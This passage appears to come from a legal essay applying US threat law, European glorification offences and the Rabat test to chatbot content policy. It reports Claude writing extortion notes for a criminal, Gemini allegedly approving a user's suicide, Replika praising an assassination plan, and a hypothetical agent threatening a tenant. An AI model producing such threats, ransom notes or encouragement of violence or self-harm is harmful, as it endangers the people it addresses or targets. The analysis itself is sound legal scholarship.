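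The Virginia law also told juries to treat the burning as evidence of an intent to intimidate. Four of the five justices struck down this presumption because it did not distinguish between a cross burned on a neighbour's lawn and one burned at a gathering of believers. Antonin Scalia, the fifth, shared their concern about intent but would not have struck the provision down outright. Clarence Thomas dissented because he did not consider cross burning expression at all. A classifier that flagged every request mentioning a burning cross would repeat Virginia's mistake of inferring intent without considering context.

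The phrase "means to communicate" divided the lower courts. According to Kovacs-Goodman and Schoenauer Sebag, three federal appeals courts required proof that the speaker intended to threaten, while the others asked only whether a reasonable person would see a threat.

The Court could have resolved this in *Elonis v. United States* (2015). After his wife left him, Anthony Elonis renamed himself "Tone Dougie" on Facebook and posted violent lyrics about her, with disclaimers that they were fictitious. In one post he wrote, "I'm not going to rest until your body is a mess." Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for seven justices, held only that the federal threats statute required more than negligence. He left open whether recklessness was enough and did not consider what the First Amendment required. Samuel Alito, agreeing in part, would have accepted recklessness. Thomas dissented and would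 have required only general intent, roughly that the speaker knew what he was saying.

### Why Counterman settled on recklessness

From 2014 to 2016, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to C. W., a local singer he had never met. She never answered, and each time she blocked him he opened a new account. Some messages were banal ("Good morning sweetheart"). In others he implied that he was watching her ("was that you in the white Jeep?") or wrote of her death ("Staying in cyber life is going to kill you"). C. W. stopped walking alone, turned down social engagements and cancelled some performances.

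The trial judge ruled that the messages were true threats because a reasonable person would see them that way, and a jury convicted Counterman of stalking. Lakier and Douek (2025) object in *The First Amendment Problem of Stalking* that the jury never had to find that he made a threat, although most of the justices wrote as if Colorado had convicted him under a threats law.

The justices had to decide what, if anything, a state must prove about the speaker's mind. Suppose a man sends a woman the message "I know where you park". There are four possible mental states:

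- **Purpose:** he wants her to feel threatened.
- **Knowledge:** he only wants her attention, but is practically certain that she will feel threatened.
- **Recklessness:** he realises there is a substantial risk that she will take it as a threat, and sends it anyway.
- **Negligence:** the risk never occurs to him, though it would occur to a reasonable person.

Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices, held that the state must prove at least recklessness. Colorado had not done so, and the Court sent the case back. She required some guilty state of mind because people who are unsure where the law draws the line tend to keep quiet about things they have every right to say. She stopped at recklessness because a stricter standard would free more people who knew they might terrify someone, while protecting, she thought, only a little more lawful speech. The Court had also used recklessness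 for false statements about public figures for more than half a century, and few people had asked for a higher standard.

Kagan explained that incitement requires intent because it is often "a hair's-breadth away" from political advocacy. *Brandenburg*, *Hess* and *Claiborne* all arose from protests against the government or the social order. In cases like *Whitney*, the Court had let states punish mere advocacy, and requiring intent was one way to avoid doing so again. In her view, speech that falls just short of a threat is usually less political and less exposed to hostile prosecutors.

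Justice Sonia Sotomayor doubted this. She agreed that Counterman should get a new hearing and that recklessness was enough for stalking, since a man who keeps opening new accounts to reach someone who has blocked him is unlikely to have threatened her by accident. But she thought the Court should not have extended the rule to single statements. She worried about a school student sending violent lyrics to a classmate, and about juries misreading the speech of religious and cultural minorities. She also pointed out that *Watts* involved an anti-war protest and *Black* a Klan rally, both plainly political. Justice Neil Gorsuch joined most of her opinion.

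A 2026 ruling in Oklahoma gives her worry some support. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Posts Such As "Every Ice Gestapo Needs Too Be Shot"* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Frizzell found that five posts on X might be unprotected true threats. In one, the defendant allegedly wrote that every agent of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, "needs shot between the eyes". The writer says that agents should be shot, but not that he will shoot them. An incitement charge would probably fail for lack of imminence. The true-threat test does not require imminence, so prosecutors have a reason to call violent advocacy a threat whenever they can.

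### The case for a reasonable person

Barrett, joined by Thomas, would have upheld Colorado's standard. She argued that threats are unprotected because they cause injury and have little value, and that neither depends on what the speaker was thinking. Courts already use objective standards for fighting words, misleading advertising and, on her reading, obscenity. A private person can also recover damages for defamation without proving recklessness. Barrett found it perverse that the Court now gave people less protection from threats to their lives than from damage to their reputations.

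She thought two existing limits protected innocent speakers. The statement must express an intent to commit unlawful violence against particular people, which excludes most offensive speech. It must also seem threatening to a reasonable listener who knows the whole context. Colorado juries, for instance, consider the wider exchange, the platform, how the speaker conveyed the message, the speaker's relationship with the recipient, and the recipient's reaction. Many states had used objective tests for years, and Counterman's lawyer struggled to name prosecutions that had come close to punishing protected speech.

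Kagan answered that an objective standard amounts to punishing negligence, and that people who fear punishment for an honest misjudgment will say less. This argument is strong for criminal law but much weaker for an AI company deciding what its model should write, because a refusal punishes nobody and a model has no obvious state of mind to examine. Barrett's standard is therefore the more useful part of *Counterman* for a content policy. A model can estimate how a reasonable recipient would take a message, though it often knows little about the relationship between sender and recipient and nothing about the recipient's reaction. Sotomayor's concern about misreading unfamiliar ways of speaking also applies to a model as much as to a jury.

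### What courts have done since 2023

Many scholars expected *Counterman* to let delusional stalkers go free and to make protective orders harder to obtain. The first empirical study of its effects, Birnholtz and Kugler's *True Threats, Public Safety, and Free Speech* (2026), found that this had largely not happened in either federal or state courts.

In the federal courts, *Counterman* had little effect on jury instructions and led to no overturned convictions. Some judges cited it as a reason to admit damaging evidence of a defendant's intent. Some state courts did vacate convictions because juries had received the wrong instructions. A minority of states applied the recklessness rule to civil cases, but most did not apply it to protective orders, and courts struck down no state stalking or harassment statutes. Birnholtz and Kugler warn that this limited effect depends on state courts reading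 the decision narrowly. Justice Barrett thought the ruling plainly covered civil orders, so the Supreme Court could still produce the results that critics feared.

Barrett and Zenor disagree on whether the Court made prosecution harder. Barrett thought it did, while Zenor expects online threats to become easier to prosecute because the state no longer has to show an intent to threaten. Both views make sense because courts had previously applied different standards. The ruling raised the standard where courts had used a reasonable-person test and lowered it where they had required intent.

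A court can still decide a case on the content of the messages before considering the speaker's state of mind. Midpage's *United States v. Dennis* summarises the appeal of Willie Dennis, which is unrelated to the Communist leaders' case of 1951. A jury convicted him of cyberstalking three partners at the firm that had ousted him. The appeals court upheld two convictions but reversed the third because the messages to that partner included no true threats. The judges drew that distinction using a full trial record, which a model reading one draft would lack.

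### A message to a real person

Suppose a user asks a model to draft a message telling his former girlfriend that he will hurt her if she does not come back. The model communicates only with the user, who is in no danger. The draft is not yet a true threat because nobody has conveyed it to another person as a serious statement of intent. If the user sends it to her, he becomes the speaker, and a court could easily find that the message meets every condition of the true-threat test.

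The conversation could then help convict him. If the model warned that the message would sound like a threat and he sent it anyway, he did almost exactly what Kagan described as recklessness. Without the warning, he could at least say he hadn't thought of the risk.

A company can deal with the missing recipient by having its model judge the draft as if the user had already sent it. This works far better for threats than for incitement, because the text of a threat often names the target and the violence. It would still miss some of the messages Counterman sent. A request for a cheerful good-morning message looks innocent unless the user mentions that the woman has blocked him several times, in which case the model has good reason to decline, however friendly the wording.

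Criminals have already used AI to threaten people, though not always with violence. Anthropic (2025) reported that a cybercriminal had used Claude Code, its AI programming tool, to steal personal data and extort at least 17 organisations. According to Particle.news' *Anthropic Details AI-Driven Extortion Spree as It Tightens Safeguards on Claude*, Claude also wrote targeted ransom notes demanding from about $75,000 to more than $500,000. The criminal was communicating with real victims and plainly meant to frighten them, but the notes would not count as true threats because they threatened the victims' data and not their safety. Extortion is a separate crime, but a company that copied the true-threat test word for word into its content rules would let its model write the notes.

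### A character that threatens its user

If a companion app's character tells its user, "I will come to your house tonight and kill you," the communication is complete, because the company's system produces the words and the user receives them. A court would probably find that the threat was not serious enough, because a reasonable user knows that a character on a phone cannot come to the house. This would be even clearer if the user had asked for a horror story.

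Not every user is in that position. Jaswant Singh Chail believed that he was talking to an angel through his chatbot, and someone in a similar state could be terrified by a threat from it. *Black* does not require the speaker to be planning the violence, so an empty threat can still count. But under Barrett's standard a court would ask how a reasonable listener would take the threat, and under Kagan's it would also have to find that someone consciously disregarded the risk of frightening the user. The company's employees would probably never have seen the threat. They might be reckless if they knew that the character often threatened users and left it running, though the justices had in mind an individual who sends the threat.

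A character can also endanger its user without threatening anyone. According to a lawsuit over the death of Jonathan Gavalas, described in Court Watch's *The Rabbit Hole*, Google's chatbot Gemini wrote to him shortly before he died, "This is the final move. I agree with it completely". Google responded that Gemini had referred him to a crisis line several times. The alleged words express approval rather than an intention to harm him, so they fall outside the true-threat test. A company that checked its characters only for threats would miss them.

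### A violent wish the target never hears

When a user tells a chatbot that he wants to kill a colleague, the user is the speaker and a program is the immediate recipient. The user is not protected merely because the colleague never hears the statement. Sotomayor noted that a true threat "need not even be communicated to the subject", and the protester in *Watts* was talking to a crowd, not to Johnson.

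It is unclear whether an AI program can count as the recipient of a threat. Justice Kagan defined a threat by what it conveys to "the person on the other end", and in a private chat there may be no such person. Recklessness is also hard to prove, because a user who thinks nobody will read the words has little reason to consider how a reader might take them.

A Florida case raises both problems. Constantin (2026) reports in *'You are never truly anonymous'* that on 26 September a woman allegedly told Claude she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and wrote the next day that she had a new gun. Anthropic's monitoring flagged the messages, its reviewers reported them, and deputies arrested her at home. Prosecutors charged her with a felony under a state law on written or electronic threats of mass shootings and terrorism. According to the sheriff, she later said she uses AI like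 a "diary".

If that is true, she has a serious argument that she did not knowingly risk frightening anyone. Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to share data with the police to prevent serious harm, so prosecutors could reply that she had notice that others might read her words. But recklessness depends on what she actually realised, and a policy she may never have read is weak evidence of that.

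In another Florida case, the defendant had also contacted his target. 박 (2026), in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, reports that in March a 25-year-old financial analyst told ChatGPT he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He described waiting for her in a car park and said that he had bought guns and sent her photographs of them, though his lawyer later said he owned none. OpenAI reported him to the FBI. He had phoned the woman from different numbers and contacted her on social media, according to Internetua's *ChatGPT допоміг ФБР зірвати план убивства у Флориді* (2026). He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation in what Colton (2026) describes as a stalking case in *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case*. Because he had contacted her directly, his plea does not settle whether his messages to ChatGPT alone were true threats.

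The law punishes threats without proof that an attack is likely mainly because threats frighten their targets, and that reason does not apply when the target never hears the words. The danger of an attack remains, and a company deciding whether to call the police has to judge it from the plan, the weapon and the date, whether or not the words meet the legal definition of a threat.

### An email nobody read

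AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, can send messages as well as write them. For example, a landlord might give an agent access to his email and tell it to collect overdue rent by whatever means work. The agent could then email a tenant that men will come and break his hands. The tenant would be as frightened as if the landlord had written the email, even though the landlord never saw it.

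The missing condition is knowledge of the contents, which comes before any question of recklessness. In a footnote, Kagan said that a person who delivers a sealed envelope without knowing that it contains a threatening letter cannot be liable for the communication. Barrett agreed that speakers must understand their own words, so the landlord would not be liable under her reasonable-person standard either.

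Unlike the messenger, who had nothing to do with the letter, the landlord set the task, chose not to check the results and stood to gain if the tenant paid. If the tenant replies, begging him to call the men off, and the landlord reads the reply but lets the agent continue, he would have a much weaker defence for the next email. He would know what kind of messages the agent was sending, even if he had not read that one. For the first email, though, there may be a frightened victim but no person who made a punishable threat under the test.

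The company that runs the agent is better placed to prevent this than a court is to punish it. The agent has the complete text and the recipient's address before it sends anything, so the company can run a separate check for threats first and hold any message that fails until the landlord has read it. If he then approves the message, he knows what it says.

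## European law: context, glorification and public provocation

An American who posts online that a railway bomber was a hero and that others should follow his example has probably committed no crime, because the post neither calls for imminent violence nor threatens anyone in particular. The same post could bring a prison sentence in Britain, France or Germany. These countries make it a crime to encourage or praise certain kinds of violence even when no attack is near, and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg can review whether a conviction went too far in restricting speech. Such laws avoid the difficulty of applying an imminence test to text that people may not read or act on for weeks. However, most of them require publication, and a private chat with an AI is not published.

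### How Strasbourg reviews a conviction

A defendant who has lost his appeals at home can complain to the European Court of Human Rights that his conviction violated Article 10. Under that article, the judges ask whether the penalty had a legal basis, pursued a legitimate aim and was necessary, but they do not decide again whether he is guilty.

Jean-Marc Rouillan, a former member of the French terrorist group Action directe, took his case to the European Court of Human Rights. In a 2016 interview, he said of the men who had attacked Paris the year before, "I thought they were very brave," as quoted by ACA-Europe (2022), an association of administrative courts. A French court sentenced him to 18 months in prison, ten of them suspended, for publicly defending terrorism. The European judges readily accepted that French law clearly covered his remarks and that preventing crime was a legitimate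 aim, according to ECHRCaseLaw's *Terrorist sentenced to 18 months in prison for pro-terrorist radio comments*. The dispute was about whether punishing him was necessary to achieve that aim.

When deciding whether a restriction on speech is necessary, national courts have a "margin of appreciation", which is some room to judge local conditions for themselves. The margin is narrow for political speech and wider for words that incite violence against a person, an official or part of the population. The judges reviewing a conviction therefore have to interpret the words before they know how strict their review should be.

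Article 17 can end a case before the Court does any of this weighing. It denies protection to people who use their Convention rights to destroy the rights of others. In 2018 the Court relied on it to reject a complaint by Roj TV, a Danish satellite channel that had promoted the PKK, a Kurdish armed group fighting the Turkish state. But the Court reserves Article 17 for extreme cases, in which the speaker's purpose is immediately clear. When the French government invoked it against a cartoonist who had celebrated the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Court refused to apply it, although he still lost under Article 10.

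### What the judges weigh

In *Perinçek v. Switzerland* (2015), the Court drew together the factors from its earlier cases. It looks at how tense the political or social background was, whether the words in context called for or justified violence or hatred, how the speaker delivered them, and how capable they were of causing harm. The Court said the outcome depends on how these factors combine rather than on any one alone.

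Doğu Perinçek, a Turkish politician, told audiences in Switzerland in 2005 that the Armenian genocide was an "international lie", and a Swiss court fined him. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 10 by ten votes to seven. The court noted that he had not called for hatred or violence, that relations between Turks and Armenians in Switzerland were not especially tense, and that about ninety years had passed since the killings.

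The background was very different in *Zana v. Turkey* (1997). Mehdi Zana, a former mayor of Diyarbakır, the main city in Turkey's Kurdish south-east, told journalists from prison that he supported the PKK's liberation movement but not massacres, and that the PKK killed women and children by mistake. A Turkish court sentenced him to twelve months in prison. Twelve of the twenty judges in Strasbourg accepted the conviction. The PKK was killing civilians in the region at the time, and they thought that such a statement by a prominent figure in a national newspaper was likely to "exacerbate an already explosive situation". The same statement by a student in a calmer year might well have been protected.

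The wording mattered more in *Sürek v. Turkey (No. 1)* (1999). Kamil Tekin Sürek was the main shareholder in a weekly review that printed two readers' letters accusing the Turkish army of massacres. The Court upheld his fine by eleven votes to six. It read the letters as "an appeal to bloody revenge by stirring up base emotions" (quoted in *European Court of Human Rights* (2008), a journal's text of a later judgment). One letter also identified people by name, which exposed them to attack. Sürek had not written either letter, but he had given the writers an outlet. On the same day, the Court ruled in his favour over interviews with a PKK leader who promised to go on fighting, because the interviews had news value and did not incite violence. A company that blocked every text in the voice of a banned group would block such interviews along with incitement.

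The timing of his drawing counted heavily against the cartoonist Denis Leroy. Voorhoof (2009), in *European Court of Human Rights*, recounts that on 11 September 2001 Leroy sent a Basque weekly a drawing of the attack on the twin towers. Its caption, adapted from an advertising slogan, read "We have all dreamt of it... Hamas did it". The paper published it two days later. Leroy said he was attacking American imperialism, but the judges thought the caption expressed approval of the killings. They also considered the political sensitivity of the Basque region and the angry letters the paper received. His fine was only €1,500, and ECHR Blog's *Judgment on Apology of Terrorism* (2008) reports that the Court unanimously found no violation.

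The publishers in the European Court of Human Rights' *Chamber judgment Orban and Others v. France* (2009) fared better. French courts had convicted them of publicly defending war crimes over *Services Spéciaux Algérie 1955-1957*, a general's memoir that described torture by French forces. The European Court unanimously found a violation. The events were more than forty years old when the book appeared, and the public had an interest in knowing about them.

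American judges applying the imminence test consider the time between the words and future violence. Strasbourg also considers how much time has passed since the violence the speaker is discussing. This is easier for a chatbot to check than some other context, because a model with web search can find out that an attack happened two days ago but usually cannot find out whether the user is a former mayor or which newspaper will print the text.

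The European Court of Human Rights' *Court finds violation of Article 10* (2022) explains that the judges found a violation in Rouillan's case because his prison sentence was too severe, "without calling into question" the principle of punishing him. They regarded his praise as indirect incitement to terrorist violence, and a French court may still punish the same words with a lighter sentence. A company that built a list of permitted texts from the cases speakers won would therefore be wrong to include his words. A chatbot's refusal is far lighter than any sentence, so the Court's reason for ruling in Rouillan's favour would rarely apply to it.

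### The offences

The European Court of Human Rights only limits what states may punish; national law defines the crimes, and EU law partly harmonises those definitions. Article 5 of Directive (EU) 2017/541, the EU's main law on terrorist crimes, requires member states to punish "public provocation to commit a terrorist offence". The offender must distribute a message to the public with intent to incite terrorism. The message must advocate terrorist offences, either directly or indirectly (for example, by glorifying terrorist acts), and cause a danger that someone may commit such an offence. Under the directive's recitals, courts should consider who wrote the message, who received it, and how significant and credible the danger was. The offence does not require an attack to take place or the danger to be immediate.

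Britain, then still an EU member, did not opt in to the directive, and its own offence is broader. *Explanation of offence* (2026), by the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, sets out the elements of that offence, which is in section 1 of the Terrorism Act 2006. The reviewer is a lawyer who examines Britain's terrorism laws independently of ministers. The defendant must publish a statement to members of the public that a reasonable person is likely to understand as direct or indirect encouragement of terrorism. Praise counts as indirect encouragement if the public could reasonably infer that they should copy the conduct "in existing circumstances". The defendant must intend to encourage people or be reckless about whether the statement will do so, but nobody has to be actually encouraged. The maximum sentence is 15 years.

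Section 140 of the German Criminal Code goes beyond terrorism. It punishes people who publicly approve of certain serious crimes, including murder, in a way that could disturb the public peace. Since 2021 it has also covered approval of crimes that nobody has yet committed. The speaker does not have to urge anyone to do anything. The speaker must act with intent, but under German law that includes foreseeing the result as possible and accepting it. The maximum sentence is three years in prison.

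Article 421-2-5 of the French Criminal Code punishes both direct provocation to terrorism and *apologie*, the public defence or praise of terrorist acts. When Rouillan challenged the *apologie* offence in 2018, France's Constitutional Council upheld it and explained that the words must encourage a favourable moral judgment of a terrorist crime or its perpetrator. They do not have to suggest that anyone should repeat the crime. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or seven if the offender used the internet.

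| Offence | State of mind | Imminence | Danger | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU public provocation | Intent to incite terrorism | No | Yes, a danger that someone may commit a terrorist offence | Yes |
| UK encouragement of terrorism | Intent or recklessness | No | No | Yes |
| German approval of crimes | Intent, including acceptance of a foreseen result | No | No actual danger, but the manner must be capable of disturbing the public peace | Yes, or approval at a meeting |
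| French *apologie* of terrorism | Deliberate public praise, with no need to want an attack | No | No | Yes, though not for direct provocation |

### A chat with no public

A user who asks a chatbot for a tribute to the railway bomber and only reads it has published nothing, so the four offences in the table do not apply, however vile the tribute is. French law can punish direct provocation in private, but presumably only if it is directed at a human being. If the user posts the same text on social media, he becomes its publisher.

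A company can handle this, as with a threatening letter, by having its model judge a draft as if the user had already posted it. This works fairly well for the British condition about copying. A model can tell an account of why the bomber's followers admired him from a tribute that ends with the hope that more will come, because the difference is mostly in the text. It works much less well for the EU's condition about danger or the German one about public peace, because those depend on the audience and the moment, which the model would have to guess.

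European offences treat Jaswant Singh Chail's messages differently from the American test, but the result is no more satisfactory. A British prosecution would not have to prove imminence, so it would not matter that the Replika chatbot called his plan to kill the Queen "very wise" eight days before he acted. But the encouragement reached only Chail, so it still fell outside section 1.

### Hall on who could be prosecuted

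Jonathan Hall, the barrister who served as Independent Reviewer until November 2026, studied this problem more closely than any other official in Britain. He tried chatbots himself while posing as an ordinary member of the public. TechInformed's *UK terrorism tsar calls for laws to tackle AI chatbot radicalisation* quotes him as saying that one of them "did not stint in its glorification of Islamic State". No crime had taken place, because the chatbot was not human. Hall then called for new laws. He was more cautious in his later annual report, *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (Hall, 2025), although he still considered radicalisation by chatbots the hardest problem that generative AI posed for terrorism law.

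A computer cannot stand trial, so prosecutors have to find a responsible person. Hall started with the user. Someone who writes propaganda with AI and publishes it is as guilty as if they had used a word processor. In what he called a "closed loop", where one person talks to a chatbot and nobody else sees the conversation, encouraging terrorism is not an offence, whether the user urges the chatbot or the chatbot urges the user. Prosecutors could still charge the user with preparing an attack or possessing instructions for one.

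Hall also considered a chatbot that posts on a platform where many people can read it. Those posts are public, but prosecutors would have to prove that the person who prompted the chatbot could predict what it would write, which Hall thought would be very difficult. His argument is convincing for a bot that chats freely with strangers, but weaker for a user who asks for a post praising a named killer and gets one.

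The people who build and supply models are even harder to prosecute. Section 1 does not cover developers, because they do not publish what the model later writes. Section 2 of the same Act covers services that give access to terrorist publications, but Hall read it as limited to publications that already exist. The Serious Crime Act 2007 punishes people who encourage or assist someone else's offence, but a closed loop contains no encouragement offence to assist. Even someone who deliberately built a chatbot to radicalise lonely people might therefore commit no terrorism offence, as long as the chatbot gave no help with attacks. Hall also thought it highly doubtful that a developer who learned of such misuse had a legal duty to stop it.

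Hall then considered a new offence modelled on the British law against making hacking tools. Prosecutors could charge someone who made or supplied a terrorist chatbot without tracing any particular user. The tool was difficult to define. An offence covering anyone who intended a model to generate encouragement of terrorism would catch a satirist experimenting with a chatbot. It might even catch the maker of a general-purpose model, because English law can treat a virtually certain result as intended, and with millions of users some terrorist output is virtually certain. Hall preferred to limit the offence to programs specifically designed to produce such material. Since it would be very hard to prove that a program was designed for the narrow category of illegal terrorist speech, he suggested targeting programs designed to stir up hatred on grounds of race, religion or sexuality.

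He was not sure that Britain needed such a law yet. He knew of no chatbot built for terrorist radicalisation, and the nearest case, Chail's, involved a virtual girlfriend. In favour of acting early, he pointed to the many isolated people online, including children, and to Parliament's slow response to the internet. As Home Secretary, Mahmood (2025) replied in *Response to the 2023 annual report* that applying terrorism law to developers posed "practical challenges", and agreed to include his recommendation in the government's plans for AI legislation.

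Hall's reluctance to extend section 1 seems right. If Parliament extended it to private communications to cover chatbots, the section would also cover conversations between friends, and Hall warned that the consequences would be far-reaching. A company can bar its own model from encouraging violence in private without affecting anyone else's conversations.

### Rules for online services

European governments also regulate the companies that carry illegal content. Regulation (EU) 2021/784, on terrorist content online, lets national authorities order a hosting service to remove such content within an hour. It applies to services that store users' content and make it available to the public, so an ordinary chat that only one user can see is not covered. A company that lets users publish their conversations or put chatbots in a public gallery may be covered for those features.

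The Digital Services Act, the EU's general law on online intermediaries, has a similar gap. Its main categories are services that carry or store users' information, platforms that spread it to the public, and search engines. Text that a model writes for one person does not clearly fit any of them. Chatbots that search the web are the most likely to qualify, because the Act defines a search engine broadly enough to include one that gives its results as prose. The strictest duties apply to search engines that the European Commission designates after they pass 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported about 120 million such users for ChatGPT's search feature in 2025. A designated company must assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content. It is much less clear whether duties for search engines would cover a speech that the model wrote without searching.

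Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 covers services on which users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), a guide by Ofcom, which enforces the Act, says that social media platforms have the same duties for AI-generated text posted by users as for human writing. It adds that the Act does not cover a chatbot that talks only to its user, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography. In February 2026 Ofcom declined to investigate xAI over its standalone Grok app but continued its investigation of X, the social network where Grok also operates. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, attributes this odd result to the Act's definitions.

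Politicians disagreed about how to close the gap. In March 2026 the House of Lords voted to make it a crime to develop or supply chatbots that produce certain content, while the government preferred to extend regulation, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026). The Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, gave ministers the power to make regulations about illegal AI-generated content (Clyde & Co, *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*). On 8 December the government opened a seven-week consultation (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots*, 2026). The plan would let Ofcom enforce the rules on illegal content against standalone chatbots, media generators and coding tools, according to The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online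 Safety Act* (2026).

Extending the Act may not be enough to cover encouragement of violence. Hall pointed out that its definition of terrorism content depends on the terrorism offences. If ministers bring private chats under the Act but leave those offences unchanged, a company could argue that its chatbot's praise for a bomber is not illegal content, because nobody published it. The new regulations would have to treat a chatbot's answer as published, or define the prohibited content another way.

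### Whether glorification offences punish politics

Critics object that offences of praise and indirect encouragement punish political opinions. The boundaries are hard to find. Macdonald (2017), in *The Terrorism Act 2006*, calls "indirect encouragement" a "nebulous" term, which the Act illustrates but does not define. The reviewer's example of glorification is sharing a picture of Brenton Tarrant, who murdered Muslims in Christchurch, New Zealand, and calling him a "hero". Most people would find that post repugnant, but calling him a hero is not telling anyone to copy him. A jury would have to infer that encouragement from the circumstances, and may do so more readily when it dislikes the cause.

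The free expression organisation ARTICLE 19 (2018) made a similar objection to a bill that extended the offence of supporting banned groups. It argued that "mere debate about the legitimacy of the struggle" could become a crime, and that even a legal opinion defending the rights of a group's members might count as support. Parliament passed the extension in 2019, requiring the speaker to be reckless about encouraging others to support the group.

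Glorification can also lead the government to ban an entire organisation. In January 2024 it banned the Islamist group Hizb ut-Tahrir, which had praised Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. The government did not say that the group had committed or prepared any attack. Hall (2026) noted in *The Terrorism Acts in 2024* that ministers could in theory ban a group without evidence that its praise had encouraged anyone, even if the group had no idea that it might. He thought this was arguably too broad.

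Governments reply that these offences do not punish opinions. The EU directive's recitals exclude "radical, polemic or controversial views" on sensitive political questions, and British law punishes praise only if the audience could infer that they should copy the violence. Governments also argue that waiting for a specific call to attack would be too late, because propagandists can inspire people they have never met. Hall cites the man who attacked a gay bar in Bratislava in October 2022, whose manifesto credited Terrorgram, an online neo-Nazi network that called past killers "saints". This is better evidence than governments usually have, although a killer's own account of what influenced him cannot rule out that he would have killed anyway.

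The reply is stronger for Britain than for France, where a favourable moral judgment is enough and Rouillan could be sentenced to prison for calling killers brave. A company adopting one of these rules would do better with the British one, which requires that the praise invite imitation. Its model could then give a student or journalist the strongest case that a banned group's supporters would make, and still refuse to write a tribute that invites imitation. A ban on all praise would probably block both.

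The British offence may change. The government has commissioned an independent review of section 1. Its scope, set out in the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Terms of Reference* (2026), includes how the offence "can and should operate in the online environment". Lownie (2026), in *UK terror watchdog*, reports that Hall told a London festival audience in October 2026 that he was now "less tolerant of free speech than perhaps many of you". Rupert Jones, a former judge, succeeded him on 23 November.

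## International standards, and one passage judged under all three systems

The European Convention binds only European states, so a company with users in Nairobi or Jakarta needs another common standard. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which more than 170 states have joined, is the obvious candidate. Article 19 limits which speech a state may restrict, and Article 20 lists speech that it must prohibit. The Rabat Plan of Action, which a group of experts wrote in 2012, sets out a six-part test for applying Article 20. Meta's Oversight Board has since used the test on social media posts, including two images that an AI system probably made.

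### What states may restrict and what they must prohibit

Article 19(3) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights sets almost the same three requirements for restricting expression as Article 10 of the European Convention: a legal basis, a listed purpose and necessity. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, is stricter with governments than the Strasbourg court in some respects. Its official reading of Article 19, *General comment No. 34* (2011), gives states no margin of appreciation, the discretion that the Strasbourg court allows national authorities. A government has to identify the precise threat in each case and show "a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat".

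The Committee also considers that laws penalising opinions about historical facts are incompatible with the Covenant. It accepts that states may criminalise praising or glorifying terrorism, but only if they define the offences clearly enough to avoid needless interference with speech. It lists "encouragement of terrorism" among these offences, citing its earlier observations on the United Kingdom. The Committee's comments are only persuasive, unlike a Strasbourg judgment, which binds the losing state.

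Article 20(2) requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. This covers a call to attack Muslims, but not a call to attack bankers, judges or members of a political party, however violent it is. A state that wants to punish a call of the latter kind has to justify doing so under Article 19(3). Speech can also fall within Article 20(2) without mentioning violence, because incitement to discrimination is enough.

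Any ban under Article 20 must also satisfy Article 19(3), so a government cannot avoid the necessity requirement by calling something hate speech. The United States joined the Covenant in 1992 with a reservation that Article 20 does not require it to restrict speech its Constitution protects, so *Brandenburg* still governs American cases.

### The six Rabat factors

The UN human rights office, OHCHR, held workshops in Vienna, Nairobi, Bangkok and Santiago in 2011 and a final meeting in Rabat, Morocco, in October 2012. About 45 experts took part. The text they adopted, printed in OHCHR's *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013), criticizes governments for often failing to prosecute real incitement while using vague incitement laws to persecute minorities.

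The experts wanted states to separate speech that should be a crime from speech that might justify only a civil suit or an administrative penalty, and to leave alone speech that is merely intolerant or uncivil. They proposed the six-part test for the criminal category. Suppose a radio presenter tells listeners that a religious minority is poisoning the wells and that people should drive it out. A court would consider:

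- **Context:** the social and political situation when the presenter spoke. The claim is far more dangerous in a week when children have fallen ill than in a quiet year.
- **Speaker:** the presenter's standing with this audience. Listeners may trust a famous host and ignore an unknown caller.
- **Intent:** whether the presenter meant to incite people against the minority. Negligence and recklessness are not enough.
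- **Content and form:** how provocative and direct the words were, and what style and arguments the presenter used.
- **Extent:** how public the broadcast was, how many people it reached, how often the station repeated it, and whether listeners had the means to act on it.
- **Likelihood, including imminence:** whether there was a reasonable probability that the broadcast would produce action against the minority. Nobody has to have acted, but the causal link should be "rather direct".

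The test's intent requirement is close to *Brandenburg*'s and stricter than that of the British offence of encouraging terrorism, which a reckless speaker can commit. The test is much vaguer about timing. Its last factor has "imminence" in its name, but the explanation does not say how soon the violence must be. A footnote borrows a definition of incitement that refers to an "imminent risk" of harm to the group from the Camden Principles, a set of standards by ARTICLE 19.

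It is also unclear whether these are six conditions or six things to weigh. A one-page summary by OHCHR (2022) treats them as conditions, all of which a statement must meet to be a crime, as does UN guidance for field staff quoted by the Carter Center. That works for intent and likelihood, which a prosecutor can prove or fail to prove. It makes less sense for context and speaker, since a speaker's status is a matter of degree and an unknown teenager can start a riot. The difference matters for a company that borrows the test, because if all six are conditions, a single unmet one is enough for the text to be allowed.

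States may still restrict some hate speech that falls below the test's threshold if they meet the requirements of Article 19, according to UN guidance in the same Carter Center collection. The UN has also put more effort into responses outside the courts. *The Muscat Plan of Action*, from the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, describes the UN's latest initiative, which began in June 2026 and relies mainly on traditional and Indigenous leaders to counter hatred that now spreads through AI as well as social media.

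### Incitement to genocide

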